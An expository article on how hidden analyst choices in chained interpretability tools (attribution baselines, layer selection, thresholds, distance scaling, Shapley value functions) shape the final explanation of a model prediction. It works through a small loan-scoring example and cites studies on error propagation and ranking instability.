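# Error propagation and hidden analyst choices in chained explanations of model predictions

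## How several explanation tools are chained to explain one prediction

An explanation chain is a sequence of interpretability tools in which each tool works on the output of the one before. Analysts build these chains to explain a single prediction by a machine-learning model, such as why a bank's scoring model turned down an applicant or why an image classifier labelled a photograph of a sheep "dog". The model itself outputs only a number or a label, and the chain produces the reason people read. Each step in the chain is called a stage, and the statement about the prediction that the last stage produces is called the final claim.

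Most stages have settings that the method does not specify, so a person or a software default must supply them. Each of these settings is an analyst choice, and it is a hidden choice if nobody reports it with the final claim. A specification is one complete set of choices for the whole chain.

Even a short chain can leave the analyst significant choices, as lending shows. A US lender that refuses credit must disclose the principal reasons, and the official commentary on that duty, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes two acceptable ways to pick them from a credit score. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or it may use the average of all applicants instead. An applicant who moved house recently could be far below one group's average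 on "length of residence" and close to the other's. The reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, but the lender decides how many to give (the CFPB says only that more than four are unlikely to help). The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so the letter can give "length of residence" as a reason without mentioning the comparison group. A 2026 rule amended the underlying regulation, but according to the US Government Accountability Office's review *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the changes concern disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs.

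### The stages of a typical chain

A feature is one piece of the input, such as the income on a loan form, a pixel in an image or a word in a text. Attribution takes the trained model and one input, and returns a score for how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Many attribution methods use gradients. A gradient measures how fast one quantity, here the model's output, changes when another changes slightly.

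The method measures each contribution against a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs. *Captum*, a paper on a software library of that name, lists black images, white images and the average of the two as common baselines, and warns that the user needs to choose carefully. But the library doesn't require a choice. Its documentation page *Integrated Gradients* covers a method that accumulates gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, and if the user names no baseline, the library uses zero for every feature. In a table of raw loan data, that baseline is an applicant with no income, but if the bank has first rescaled every column around its average, it is an applicant who is average in every feature.

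Default settings also determine less visible parts of an explanation. SHAP, a library that divides a prediction among its features, has a tool for models built from decision trees. The tool treats features that depend on each other differently depending on whether the user supplies a background data set. For a two-class model built with XGBoost, a tree package, the scores add up to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to that of its opposite) by default, but the user can choose probabilities instead.

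Attribution identifies the parts of the input that matter to the output but does not show how the model represents them. To study that, the analyst examines the model's internal computations. A neural network computes in layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives and passes on the results, called activations. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, one unit receives three feature values, combines them into a raw value of −2.0, applies a fixed function and passes on an activation of 0.12. The activations of a whole layer, listed together, form an embedding of the input. Layer selection takes an input and a network and returns an embedding. The analyst must choose which layer to read, and even ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, has 20 convolutional layers (layers that scan the image for local patterns).

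The next stage searches the training examples, the labelled cases from which the model learned, for precedents. It takes the embedding, or some other representation of the case, and returns a list of examples ranked by a rule called the relevance metric. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) distinguishes similar examples, which lie closest to the case, from influential instances, which had the greatest effect on the trained model. A similar example is not always influential, since a near-duplicate of the case may have had little effect if the training set holds hundreds like it. Similarity also depends on which representation is used to measure it. Distances between raw inputs describe the data more than the model, so many methods measure distances between embeddings.

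*Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) leaves the layer, the number of neighbours and the distance measure open at this point. Other chains order the stages differently. Poché and colleagues describe COLE, a method by Kenny and Keane that computes an attribution map for every training example and then searches for neighbours among the maps. Any choice made in computing the maps therefore affects which training examples the analyst sees.

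A threshold determines which scored items count as important and go on to the next stage, such as the five highest-scoring words, the top tenth of the pixels, or the four reasons in a letter. A chain can apply one threshold to the training examples and another to the features inside them. The explanation leaves out a feature that scores just below the threshold, just as it leaves out one that scores zero.

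The last stage turns the short list into a sentence, which takes a good deal of judgement. Dong and colleagues used layer 14 of their network to retrieve ten training images for a photograph of a blue car. They concluded that the network relied on the shape of the car's front and the visible tyres, and that colour, which six of the ten images shared with the photograph, played a secondary part. Another reader of the same images might have ranked colour higher. Poché and colleagues similarly point out that a person shown two things that are both red and round may settle on the colour while the model responds to the shape.

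### Training-feature attribution

One published chain, training-feature attribution, combines two of these tools by finding the training examples that most influenced a prediction and then scoring the features inside those examples. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) introduced it for text in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They wanted to detect models that rely on accidental patterns in their training data, such as a toxicity detector that reacts to exclamation marks. Scoring the words of a harmless tweet can only highlight words in that tweet, and retrieving an influential training text leaves the analyst to guess what made it influential. In this example, the chain retrieves the training text "shut up!" and highlights the "!".

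They added a classifier to BERT, a language model. For each test text, the chain scores every training text for relevance. It then scores each word in the retrieved texts, in one variant by the gradient of the relevance score with respect to that word. To get a short answer, they took the top and bottom 10% of the training texts by relevance, extracted the highest-scoring word from each, and kept the five words that appeared most often.

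Film reviews gave the researchers a test with a known answer, because some contain a rating such as "6/10". When they inverted those ratings in 100 test reviews, 34% of the model's predictions flipped, so the model was clearly using the ratings. How often a number appeared among the chain's top five words depended on both the relevance metric and the second tool. With Euclidean distance as the metric, a number appeared for 84% of the reviews using plain gradients, 53% using integrated gradients, and 99% using a simple classifier trained to tell the most relevant texts from the least relevant. With relative influence, which estimates a training example's effect on the prediction and discounts examples that affect predictions generally, the figures were 98% for plain gradients, 78% for integrated gradients, and 48% for the classifier. The classifier was the best second tool with Euclidean distance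 but the worst with relative influence, so analysts need to know the first tool to choose the second sensibly.

The pairings that worked well on one task also did not work well on another. In the second task, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it was known to use shared words as a shortcut. The two Euclidean pairings that the researchers tested exposed this shortcut in 71.6% and 80.9% of cases, compared with 37.9% and 39.5% for the pairings with relative influence.

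The chain helped people find artifacts that the researchers had planted in film reviews. Nine graduate students identified 47.0% of the artifacts with training-feature attribution, 31.6% with feature scores alone and 3.7% with retrieved reviews alone. The group was small, though the chain's lead over either tool alone was wide.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, brought the method to images. Their chain starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. For each image they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. This gradient shows which parameter changes would alter the error on that image. The relevance of a training image is the cosine of the angle between its gradient and that of the test image:

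S(train, test) = cos(∇θ L(train), ∇θ L(test))

A high score means that further training on the training image would reduce the error on the test image, and a negative score means that it would increase the error. The second stage takes the gradient of S with respect to the pixels of the training image. Small changes to the pixels with the largest values would most alter the training image's relevance to the test image. Raw gradient maps are speckled, so Bacha and George use SmoothGrad, which averages the maps over many copies of the training image with random noise added.

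A toy calculation shows what the chain should produce. A linear model is fitted to y = x₁ + x₂ using training points that all have x₂ = 0, except for one at (0, c). For a test point (0, t), the model predicts tc²/(c² + λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Retrieval assigns all of that prediction to the exceptional training point, and training-feature attribution assigns it to that point's second coordinate. This decomposition is exact for the linear model, but in a deep network the same scores are only local approximations.

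Two image examples show how the chain works. In one, a classifier called a sheep a dog. The most harmful training images were a dalmatian and a picture of both a dog and a sheep, and the pixel map for the second picture highlighted the dog. In the other example, Bacha and George pasted a red square into the corner of every training image of a sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. A standard attribution map of one such test image highlighted the sheep because the image had no square. The chain retrieved training images of sheep with the square and highlighted the square. Bacha and George had added the square themselves, so they knew the correct explanation.

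They also checked the map numerically. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels in relevant training images, filled in the rest with the data set's mean, and trained the network for one more step on the result. With 20% of the pixels kept, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, compared with a rise of 0.083 when the 20% were chosen at random. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels, and at 70% the confidence interval included zero. This is fair evidence that the map finds pixels that matter to the next training step, but less direct evidence about what shaped the existing model, because the images came from a pool that the network had not yet trained on.

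Both versions needed a long list of choices.

| Stage | Pezeshkpour and colleagues (text) | Bacha and George (images) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance metric | Euclidean distance or relative influence | Gradient cosine, with influence functions as an alternative |
| Network and layer | BERT, last layer only for gradient-based retrieval | ResNet-18 in the main image cases; inner layers and two other networks for comparison |
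| Training examples kept | Top and bottom 10%, or the ten most and ten least influential | Top three for display, 20 most helpful for the numerical check, ten most harmful in a further patch experiment |
| Feature score | Gradients, integrated gradients or a word classifier | Pixel gradients averaged over 20, 30 or 50 noisy copies |
| Threshold on features | Top word per text, then the five most frequent | Top 10% of pixels in the patch experiment, 10% to 100% in the numerical check |

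Both papers state these settings, but a sentence such as "the model relied on the red square" omits them. The settings become hidden choices when somebody repeats that sentence on its own.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists encountered this problem earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called the many decisions that a scientist makes while collecting and analysing data "researcher degrees of freedom". In about 30 journal articles, they found different rules for which reaction times were "too fast", including those below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, and observed that "none of these decisions is necessarily incorrect". In their simulations, a researcher who could vary just four common decisions and report whichever analysis gave a significant result would find an effect in about 61% of data sets that contained none, compared with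 the nominal rate of 5%. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) added that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis. If different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable analysis, the result still depends on the researcher's freedom to choose.

Explanation chains don't have to pass a significance test, but analysts still adjust them after seeing the output. Bacha and George chose a noise level of 5% to 20% of the pixel range partly by looking at the maps that different levels produced. This is sensible, and it is also the kind of choice Gelman and Loken had in mind.

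Such a choice is easy to confuse with a mistake or with random variation. An analyst who reads SHAP's log-odds scores as percentage points has made a mistake that a colleague can correct. Random variation makes two SmoothGrad maps differ even when the analyst uses the same settings, and averaging over more noisy copies of the input shrinks the difference. The analyst also chooses how much noise to add. Both 5% and 20% fall within the range that Bacha and George recommend, so neither is an error, and averaging over more copies will not generally make the two resulting maps agree. A reader who hears only the final claim cannot tell that the other map was available. The analyst may not know either, if the setting was a default like Captum's zero baseline.

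## How an early choice reaches the final conclusion

How an analyst's early choice affects the final claim depends partly on the stages that follow. A smooth stage turns a small change in its input into a roughly proportional change in its output, while a stage that ranks items or applies a cut-off either removes the change or produces a different answer. Choices also interact, so one setting can determine whether another has any effect. An early choice is hard to trace from the end of the chain because each stage passes on its result without a record of the settings behind it.

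### A loan decision with eight specifications

A small loan model is enough to show all four. It scores an applicant as

f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃

where x₁ is income in tens of thousands of dollars, x₂ is years in the current job, and x₃ is 1 for an existing customer and 0 for anyone else. Approval needs a score of 8. The applicant has the values (4, 2, 1), scores 15 and gets the loan. The bank wants to explain the approval by pointing to the most similar earlier one.

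The chain has three stages, and each leaves one choice open. In the attribution stage, the choice is the baseline. This stage multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value, which is what integrated gradients gives for a linear model. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the default in Captum, the scores are (8, 6, 1). The other baseline, (3.5, 0.5, 1), represents an average applicant slightly above the passing mark, similar to one of the two comparison groups that the CFPB accepts for refusals. With that baseline, the scores are (1, 4.5, 0). The income score falls from 8 to 1 because the applicant earns only slightly more than the comparison group.

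The threshold stage keeps every feature whose share of the total attribution meets a cutoff, either 50% or 15%. The retrieval stage then uses only those features to find the nearer of two approved cases, A = (4, 0, 1) and B = (1, 2, 1). It can measure distance in raw units or first divide each feature by its standard deviation (3 for income and 1 for years in the job). A and B both score 9. A has the applicant's income but had just started work, while B has the applicant's two years in the job but a quarter of the income. A bank that retrieves A would naturally say that the applicant's income secured the loan, and a bank that retrieves B would credit the time in the job.

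| Baseline | Threshold | Features kept (share of total) | Distance | To A | To B | Case retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 50% | Income (53%) | Raw | 0 | 3 | A |
| (0, 0, 0) | 50% | Income (53%) | Scaled | 0 | 1 | A |
| (0, 0, 0) | 15% | Income (53%), years (40%) | Raw | 2 | 3 | A |
| (0, 0, 0) | 15% | Income (53%), years (40%) | Scaled | 2 | 1 | B |
| (3.5, 0.5, 1) | 50% | Years (82%) | Raw | 2 | 0 | B |
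| (3.5, 0.5, 1) | 50% | Years (82%) | Scaled | 2 | 0 | B |
| (3.5, 0.5, 1) | 15% | Income (18%), years (82%) | Raw | 2 | 3 | A |
| (3.5, 0.5, 1) | 15% | Income (18%), years (82%) | Scaled | 2 | 1 | B |

Four specifications retrieve A and four retrieve B, although all eight use the same model, applicant and earlier cases. At the 50% threshold, only the baseline affects which case is retrieved. One feature passes the threshold, and the baseline determines whether it is income, on which the applicant matches A exactly, or years, on which the applicant matches B exactly. Scaling has no effect at this threshold because dividing every distance by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

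At the 15% threshold, only the scaling affects whether A or B is nearer, because both baselines give the retrieval stage the same two features. In raw units, A is nearer because its gap of two years is smaller than B's income gap of 3. After scaling, B is nearer because its income gap is one standard deviation, while A's gap in years is two.

Real data sets have the same problem with units. *Importance of Feature Scaling*, a page in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses a data set of wines in which the chemical proline ranges up to 1,000 and hue only from 1 to 10. Without scaling, a nearest-neighbour model compares the wines mostly by proline. With scaling, both features count about equally, and the model draws a completely different boundary between the classes.

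### Small changes in smooth stages

To follow a small change through a smooth stage, an analyst needs the stage's Jacobian, J. This is a table of rates in which each entry gives the speed at which one output changes as one input changes. A second table, the covariance matrix Σ, describes how the inputs vary, with their variances on the diagonal and their joint variation elsewhere. The covariance of the output is then approximately

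J Σ Jᵀ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, derive this for explanations in two steps. They first replace the explanation method with a straight-line approximation around the input, so that a small change Δx alters the explanation by JΔx. They then apply a standard rule of statistics, that multiplying a random vector by a fixed matrix J turns its covariance Σ into JΣJᵀ.

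The chain rule of calculus extends the formula to several stages. If two stages have Jacobians J₁ and J₂, the whole chain has the Jacobian J₂J₁, and the covariance of its output is about J₂J₁ΣJ₁ᵀJ₂ᵀ. Because the Jacobians multiply, a later stage can shrink a change that an earlier stage enlarged, or enlarge it further.

In the loan example, suppose that the three baseline values vary independently around zero, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attribution stage multiplies these variations by the weights, so the three scores have standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 0.5. The next calculation divides each score by the total. Income's share is 8/15, or 53.3%, and its rates of change with respect to the three scores are (7, −8, −8)/225. Multiplying these by the attribution stage's rates, which are −2, −3 and −1, gives (−14, 24, 8)/225 for the two steps together. The standard deviation of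 income's share is therefore

0.5 × √(14² + 24² + 8²) / 225 ≈ 0.064

or 6.4 percentage points. The 50% threshold is only 3.3 points below the share, so fairly ordinary variation in the baseline could push income below it.

The formula works only for small changes, and switching baselines is often a large change. For the move from (0, 0, 0) to (3.5, 0.5, 1), the same rates give a drop in income's share to about 40%, but it actually drops to 18%. Some choices, such as which layer to read, have no rate of change. Chiaburu and colleagues include the explanation method's numerical settings in their general formula, but their experiments vary only the input and the model's weights. In those experiments, the approximation held for some methods and failed for others.

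A stage can also add variation of its own, as SmoothGrad does with its random noise. The law of total variance separates this from what the stage inherits:

Var(output) = Var(average output for a given input) + average of Var(output for a given input)

The first term on the right is the variance inherited from the input, since it would be zero if the input never varied, and the second is the variance the stage adds. Péron, Calafiura and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN*, apply the law to a chain of models that reconstructs particle tracks from detector signals. They reverse the labels, calling the first term intrinsic and the second propagated, but their equation is correct. They also explain that no simple formula converts the variance of one stage into the variance of the next, because both terms depend on how the stage responds to every possible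 input, which nobody can write down for a realistic network.

### Rankings, cut-offs and nearest examples

The particle-tracking chain also contains a cut-off. One of its networks scores possible connections between detector signals and drops those with low scores, which reduces about 100,000 connections to about 10,000. Two slightly different versions of this network may drop different connections, so the next network receives a different graph. To compare the results despite this, Péron and colleagues ran the scoring network 100 times with random variation and calculated each connection's later statistics only from the runs in which it was kept.

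Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* with a vote between two candidates. One leads by 51% to 49%, and removing a single voter reverses the figures, so a small change in the scores changes the winner. They call ranking "intrinsically discontinuous", and the same is true of selecting the top few items.

The same thing can happen at the 50% threshold in the loan example. If the analyst raises the baseline income from zero to $5,000 and leaves the other values at zero, the attribution scores become (7, 6, 1), and income has exactly half the total. Raising the baseline by one more dollar puts income below the threshold. Years in the job has only 43%, so no feature passes and the retrieval stage has nothing to compare. At the 15% threshold, income still passes even after the much larger fall in its share from 53% to 18%.

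The covariance formula cannot detect this danger. A small change in the scores usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so the ranking's rate of change is zero, except at a tie, where it is undefined. The formula therefore gives no variation even when the scores are nearly tied and the ranking could easily reverse. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest extending their method to example-based explanations, using either the similarities of the retrieved examples or their ranks. That should work for the similarities where they change smoothly, but not for the ranks.

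The size of the gap between two scores is more informative. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) includes a simple test for two independent scores with averages μᵢ > μⱼ and variances σᵢ² and σⱼ². If

σᵢ² + σⱼ² ≤ ε(μᵢ − μⱼ)²

then the score with the higher average comes out ahead with a probability of at least 1 − ε. With the baseline variation assumed above, years in the job (average 6, variance 2.25) outranks existing custom (average 1, variance 0.25) at least 90% of the time. For income against years in the job, the guarantee is only 19%. The test is very cautious, because it assumes nothing about the shape of the variation. If the variation followed a normal distribution, income would come first about 87% of the time. Even so, a bank that kept only the top feature would sometimes keep a different one.

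Liang and colleagues propose avoiding such reversals with an "inflated" selection, which returns more than the requested number of items when the scores near the boundary are almost tied. If two sets of scores differ by less than a chosen amount, the method guarantees that the two selections share at least as many items as the analyst requested. The rest of a chain may still be unstable. For example, a bank that treated income and years in the job as a near tie would keep both, and the retrieved case would then depend on how distances are scaled.

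Two experiments suggest that top-ranked lists can be unstable even when summary figures look steady. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features. One language model describes each feature in words, and a second scores the description. For one of the four scoring methods they tested, the average score on a small model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But when they drew a new random sample of examples from the same collection, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten no more than expected by chance. The same was true of two other scoring methods. The wording of the descriptions stayed similar, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. This experiment concerns labels for features rather than reasons for single predictions,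 but the selection step is the same.

A choice made before the explanation starts can also determine what passes the cut-off. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, one for each combination of 100 strengths of regularisation (the penalty on large weights) and 100 ways of splitting the patients into training and test sets. Average accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strongly and weakly regularised models, but their most important genes differed much more. The gene HMGCS2 ranked in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for the strongly regularised models and in none for the weakly regularised ones.

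Bensmail then simulated the common practice of averaging explanations over a range of regularisation strengths and reporting the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports that used a conventional range. A typical report of this kind included about three of the eleven genes specific to the most strongly regularised models, compared with about nine when the range was centred on those models. The models' accuracy would have given a reader no reason to prefer one range to another.

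### Choices that interact

Two choices interact when the effect of changing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the loan example, the chain retrieves A with the baseline (0, 0, 0), the 50% threshold and raw distance. It still retrieves A if the analyst only lowers the threshold or only scales the distances, but it retrieves B if the analyst does both. An analyst who changed one setting at a time from this starting point would wrongly conclude that neither the threshold nor the scaling affects the result.

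Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, found this one-at-a-time approach in many highly cited studies of mathematical models. They illustrate its weakness with a cube whose sides represent the ranges of three settings. Moving one setting at a time from the centre can reach the cube's faces but not its corners, so every point tested lies within the sphere that just fits inside the cube. With three settings the sphere fills about half of the volume, but with ten it fills only 0.25%. Similarly, an explanation chain with ten two-way choices has 1,024 possible specifications, and changing one choice at a time from a baseline tests only 11 of them.

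Saltelli and colleagues give reasons why researchers still change one setting at a time. A result is easy to interpret when only one thing has changed, and a model is more likely to crash when many settings change together. Researchers may also be reluctant to publish the inconveniently wide range of results that a full test can produce. The first reason is partly valid for explanation chains. An analyst who sees A become B after changing only the baseline knows that the baseline caused the change, at least for that combination of the other settings.

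Running every specification does not solve the problem if the analyst summarises the results badly. Researchers often fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the choices, and treat each coefficient as the importance of that choice. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), a paper on how to measure the importance of analysis decisions, objects that this method assumes the choices have independent effects that add up. In the loan example, two of the four specifications at each threshold retrieve A. Such a regression would therefore give the threshold a coefficient of zero, even though the threshold determines whether the baseline or the scaling decides the result.

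Another measure described in the same paper works better here. It counts how often changing one choice alone changes the outcome, across all settings of the others. This happens half the time for each of the threshold, the baseline and the scaling.

Interactions also occur in published chains, as with the word-scoring tools that Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared, whose relative merits depended on the relevance metric.

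### The lost record

A stage's output usually doesn't show how the analyst produced it. Captum's integrated gradients function returns one score for each input value and, on request, an estimate of the numerical error. It does not return the baseline, the number of steps along the path (50 by default) or the rule for summing the gradients. The next stage needs only the scores, so the chain runs without these details.

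At first, a reader can recover some of the lost information. The loan model is linear, so anyone who has it and the scores (8, 6, 1) can work out the baseline. For example, income has a value of 4, a weight of 2 and a score of 8, so its baseline must be 4 − 8/2 = 0. In a deep network, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. The reader can therefore calculate the output for the baseline but generally not the baseline itself, because many inputs can produce the same output.

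The threshold removes even that clue, because at 15% both baselines leave the same two feature names. After retrieval, only the letter A or B remains. Each letter is consistent with four specifications, so a reader cannot tell from the final claim which specification the bank used.

Attribution alone involves more choices than the loan example includes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, group them under five headings:

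- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- the range of altered inputs that counts as local
- the rule for distributing a quantity backwards through the network

Not every method uses all five assumptions, but Sarpong and Commey argue that every method depends on some of them and that users rarely see them. They want researchers to report the assumptions with the scores, and they propose a ten-item checklist for doing so.

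Such a report must accompany the result from the beginning. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about software built around language models in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*. In their example, an assistant answers staff questions about company policy. If its search finds too few relevant clauses, the system can record this and search again, or warn the reader. But if one component fails to pass the warning on, later human oversight cannot restore it. A signal can also change meaning as it is passed on, for instance when a score for one draft answer is later used as evidence that the whole system is fit for use.

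A list of settings may not tell the reader how those settings affected the result. For 43 of Bensmail's 50 simulated researchers, the averaged gene panel combined the genes of strongly and weakly regularised models more fully than any single model the researcher had trained. Even if the exact range of regularisation strengths were known, somebody would have to compare the panel with the individual models to find this out.

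### Whether reliability multiplies

People often estimate the reliability of a chain by multiplying the reliabilities of its stages. If three stages are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%.

Without independence, the probability that all three stages are right can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Suppose each stage makes 10 errors in 100 cases. If no two stages fail on the same case, 30 cases contain an error and 70 do not. The number of error-free cases rises to 90 if all three stages fail on the same 10 cases. In general, the probability that every stage is right is at least 1 minus the sum of the error rates (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the reliability of the least reliable stage.

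*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) studies a three-stage chain that finds names in a text, links each name to an entry in a database and assigns it a type. Each stage produces a set of possible answers, calibrated to include the right one at least 90% of the time. Kotte writes that, if errors are independent, the three stages together succeed "at most 72.9%" of the time. This is too strong, because 72.9% is the minimum when each stage succeeds at least 90% of the time. Without independence the minimum is 70%, which follows from the union bound that Kotte uses elsewhere in the paper.

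Kotte's own measurements also exceed the supposed ceiling of 72.9%, since all three stages succeeded together in 86.5% of cases when each was calibrated separately. The errors were concentrated where the first stage was less confident. In a test on 500 sentences, all three stages succeeded on all 400 sentences where the first stage was most confident, but on only 30% of the remaining 100. In a synthetic version with six stages, joint success did fall to about 53%, which matches 0.9⁶. Multiplying the stages' success rates can therefore be accurate, but an analyst needs evidence about the errors before relying on it.

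The correct joint figure is the chance that every stage is right, but the final claim can be right even when some stages are wrong. Suppose the baseline (0, 0, 0), the 50% threshold and raw distance are the right settings for the loan example, so that A is the right case to retrieve. An analyst who mistakenly uses the other baseline retrieves B. If the analyst also mistakenly uses the 15% threshold, the chain retrieves A again, because the second mistake cancels the first. If the 15% threshold were the right setting, the wrong baseline would have done no harm. Provided the final claim is correct whenever every stage is right, a chain of three such stages still gives a correct claim at least 70% of the time, and could in principle do so every time.

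How well a chain recovers from an error depends partly on what the later stages can see. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested this with language models that solved arithmetic problems in four stages. They inserted a wrong value at the first stage. When each later stage saw only the message from the stage before, three of the four models kept between 23% and 37% of the accuracy that they had without the error. When all the later stages could also see the original problem, those models kept about 70%. (For the fourth model, the error had no detectable cost in either case.)

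The content of the problem made the difference, not the extra length of the prompt. When Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem with a blank, the model they studied most closely kept only 22% of its accuracy. Most of the benefit came from giving the problem to the stage right after the error, which took the same model from 37% to 76%. These systems solved arithmetic problems rather than explaining predictions, so the figures do not carry over directly. But the retrieval stage in the loan example resembles the solvers that received only the previous message. It receives the names of the features that passed the threshold, without their scores or access to the model, so it cannot detect that the baseline was poor.

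## The view that each choice sets a different question

One view of the variation between explanations is that an analyst who changes the baseline is asking a different question, because an attribution compares the prediction with a baseline. If two analysts use different baselines and both calculate correctly, both answers are right even if they differ, just as a town's distance from Paris can differ from its distance from Rome. Calling a baseline poor assumes that another would have been right, and this view rejects that assumption.

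Baselines are the best case for this view because the questions are easy to put into words. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a geoscience paper by Mamalakis and colleagues, calls attribution without a baseline "an ill-defined task" and points out that even very simple models need one. The researchers trained a network to predict the global average temperature from a map of a year's temperatures, and explained its predictions with three baselines. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, spell out what the scores explained in each case:

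- With a baseline of zero, they explained why the network predicted 15.4°C and not 0°C, and gave credit to broad areas of the tropics and subtropics.
- With the average map for 1850–1880, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans.
- With the map for 2025, they explained why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler than 2025, and were small.

A climate scientist could want any of these answers, and would have no reason to expect the three maps to match.

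### Integrated gradients and completeness

The formula for integrated gradients shows where the question enters. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x; x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the straight line between them, and the factor in front is the change in that feature from baseline to input.

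The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the gradient times the feature's total change along the line. Adding up those changes from one end of the line to the other gives the whole difference in output. A new baseline therefore changes the total that the method divides among the features. In the loan example, the total is 15 with the zero baseline but 5.5 with the average applicant, who scores 9.5.

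The division can change even when the total does not. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), both features rise together and each receives ½. From the baseline (1, 0), x₁ does not change, so it receives 0 and x₂ receives 1. The output is 0 at both baselines, so both sets of scores divide a difference of 1. The first set explains the effect of raising both features from 0 to 1, and the second explains the effect of raising only x₂ when x₁ is already 1.

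### Shapley values and missing features

The Shapley value, on which SHAP relies, divides up a difference in another way. It imagines that the features become known one at a time in a random order, and gives each feature the average change in output at the moment it becomes known:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes i, and d is the number of features. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i. The value function, v(S), stands for the model's output when only the features in S are known. But most models cannot run with features missing, so the analyst has to decide what to put in their place.

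Sarpong and Commey describe three common value functions, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a bank records whether each applicant owns a home and whether they pay property tax. Half the applicants have 1 in both columns and half have 0 in both. The model outputs the value in the first column, and the applicant whose prediction is being explained has the values (1, 1). In the table, xₛ means the applicant's known features and the subscript r marks the rest.

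| Value function | v(S) | Score for owning a home | Score for paying tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Average of f(xₛ, X′ᵣ), with X′ᵣ taken from all applicants | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | Average of f(X) over applicants with Xₛ = xₛ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Single-reference, baseline (0, 0) | f(xₛ, x′ᵣ) | 1 | 0 |

The conditional version gives property tax half the credit, even though the model never uses it, because paying the tax implies that the applicant owns a home. The interventional version gives it no credit, but computing it requires running the model on people who pay the tax without owning a home, and there are none in the data. The interventional scores would suit an auditor checking which columns the model uses, while someone who wants to know which facts about the applicant make the output predictable would want the conditional ones.

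The interventional and conditional versions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem by Janzing and colleagues that, for perfectly correlated features, the two can differ by an arbitrary factor. They say age, tenure and account balance are often correlated in credit scoring. The single-reference version can differ from both even when the features are independent, because it measures from one baseline while the others measure from an average. A user of SHAP's tool for tree models chooses between versions by supplying or leaving out a background data set, perhaps without realising that this changes the question.

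### A system with known equations

Higgs and colleagues tested attribution methods on a system whose equations are fully known, which helps in judging whether baselines matter only because neural networks are erratic. The system, Lorenz-63, is a simplified model of convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. It has three variables, x, y and z, whose values trace out a butterfly shape with two lobes. The researchers trained a network to forecast the variables a short time ahead, and it did so almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999).

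They then explained the same forecasts using integrated gradients with two different baselines. With the average state as the baseline, the two lobes looked roughly symmetrical and y was the most important variable overall. With an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe as the baseline, the symmetry disappeared, and importance rose from close to zero near that edge towards the right lobe, where the variables differed most from the baseline. "Neither picture is wrong," they write, since the network and the method were the same in both cases. They conclude that an "important" variable may simply be far from the chosen baseline.

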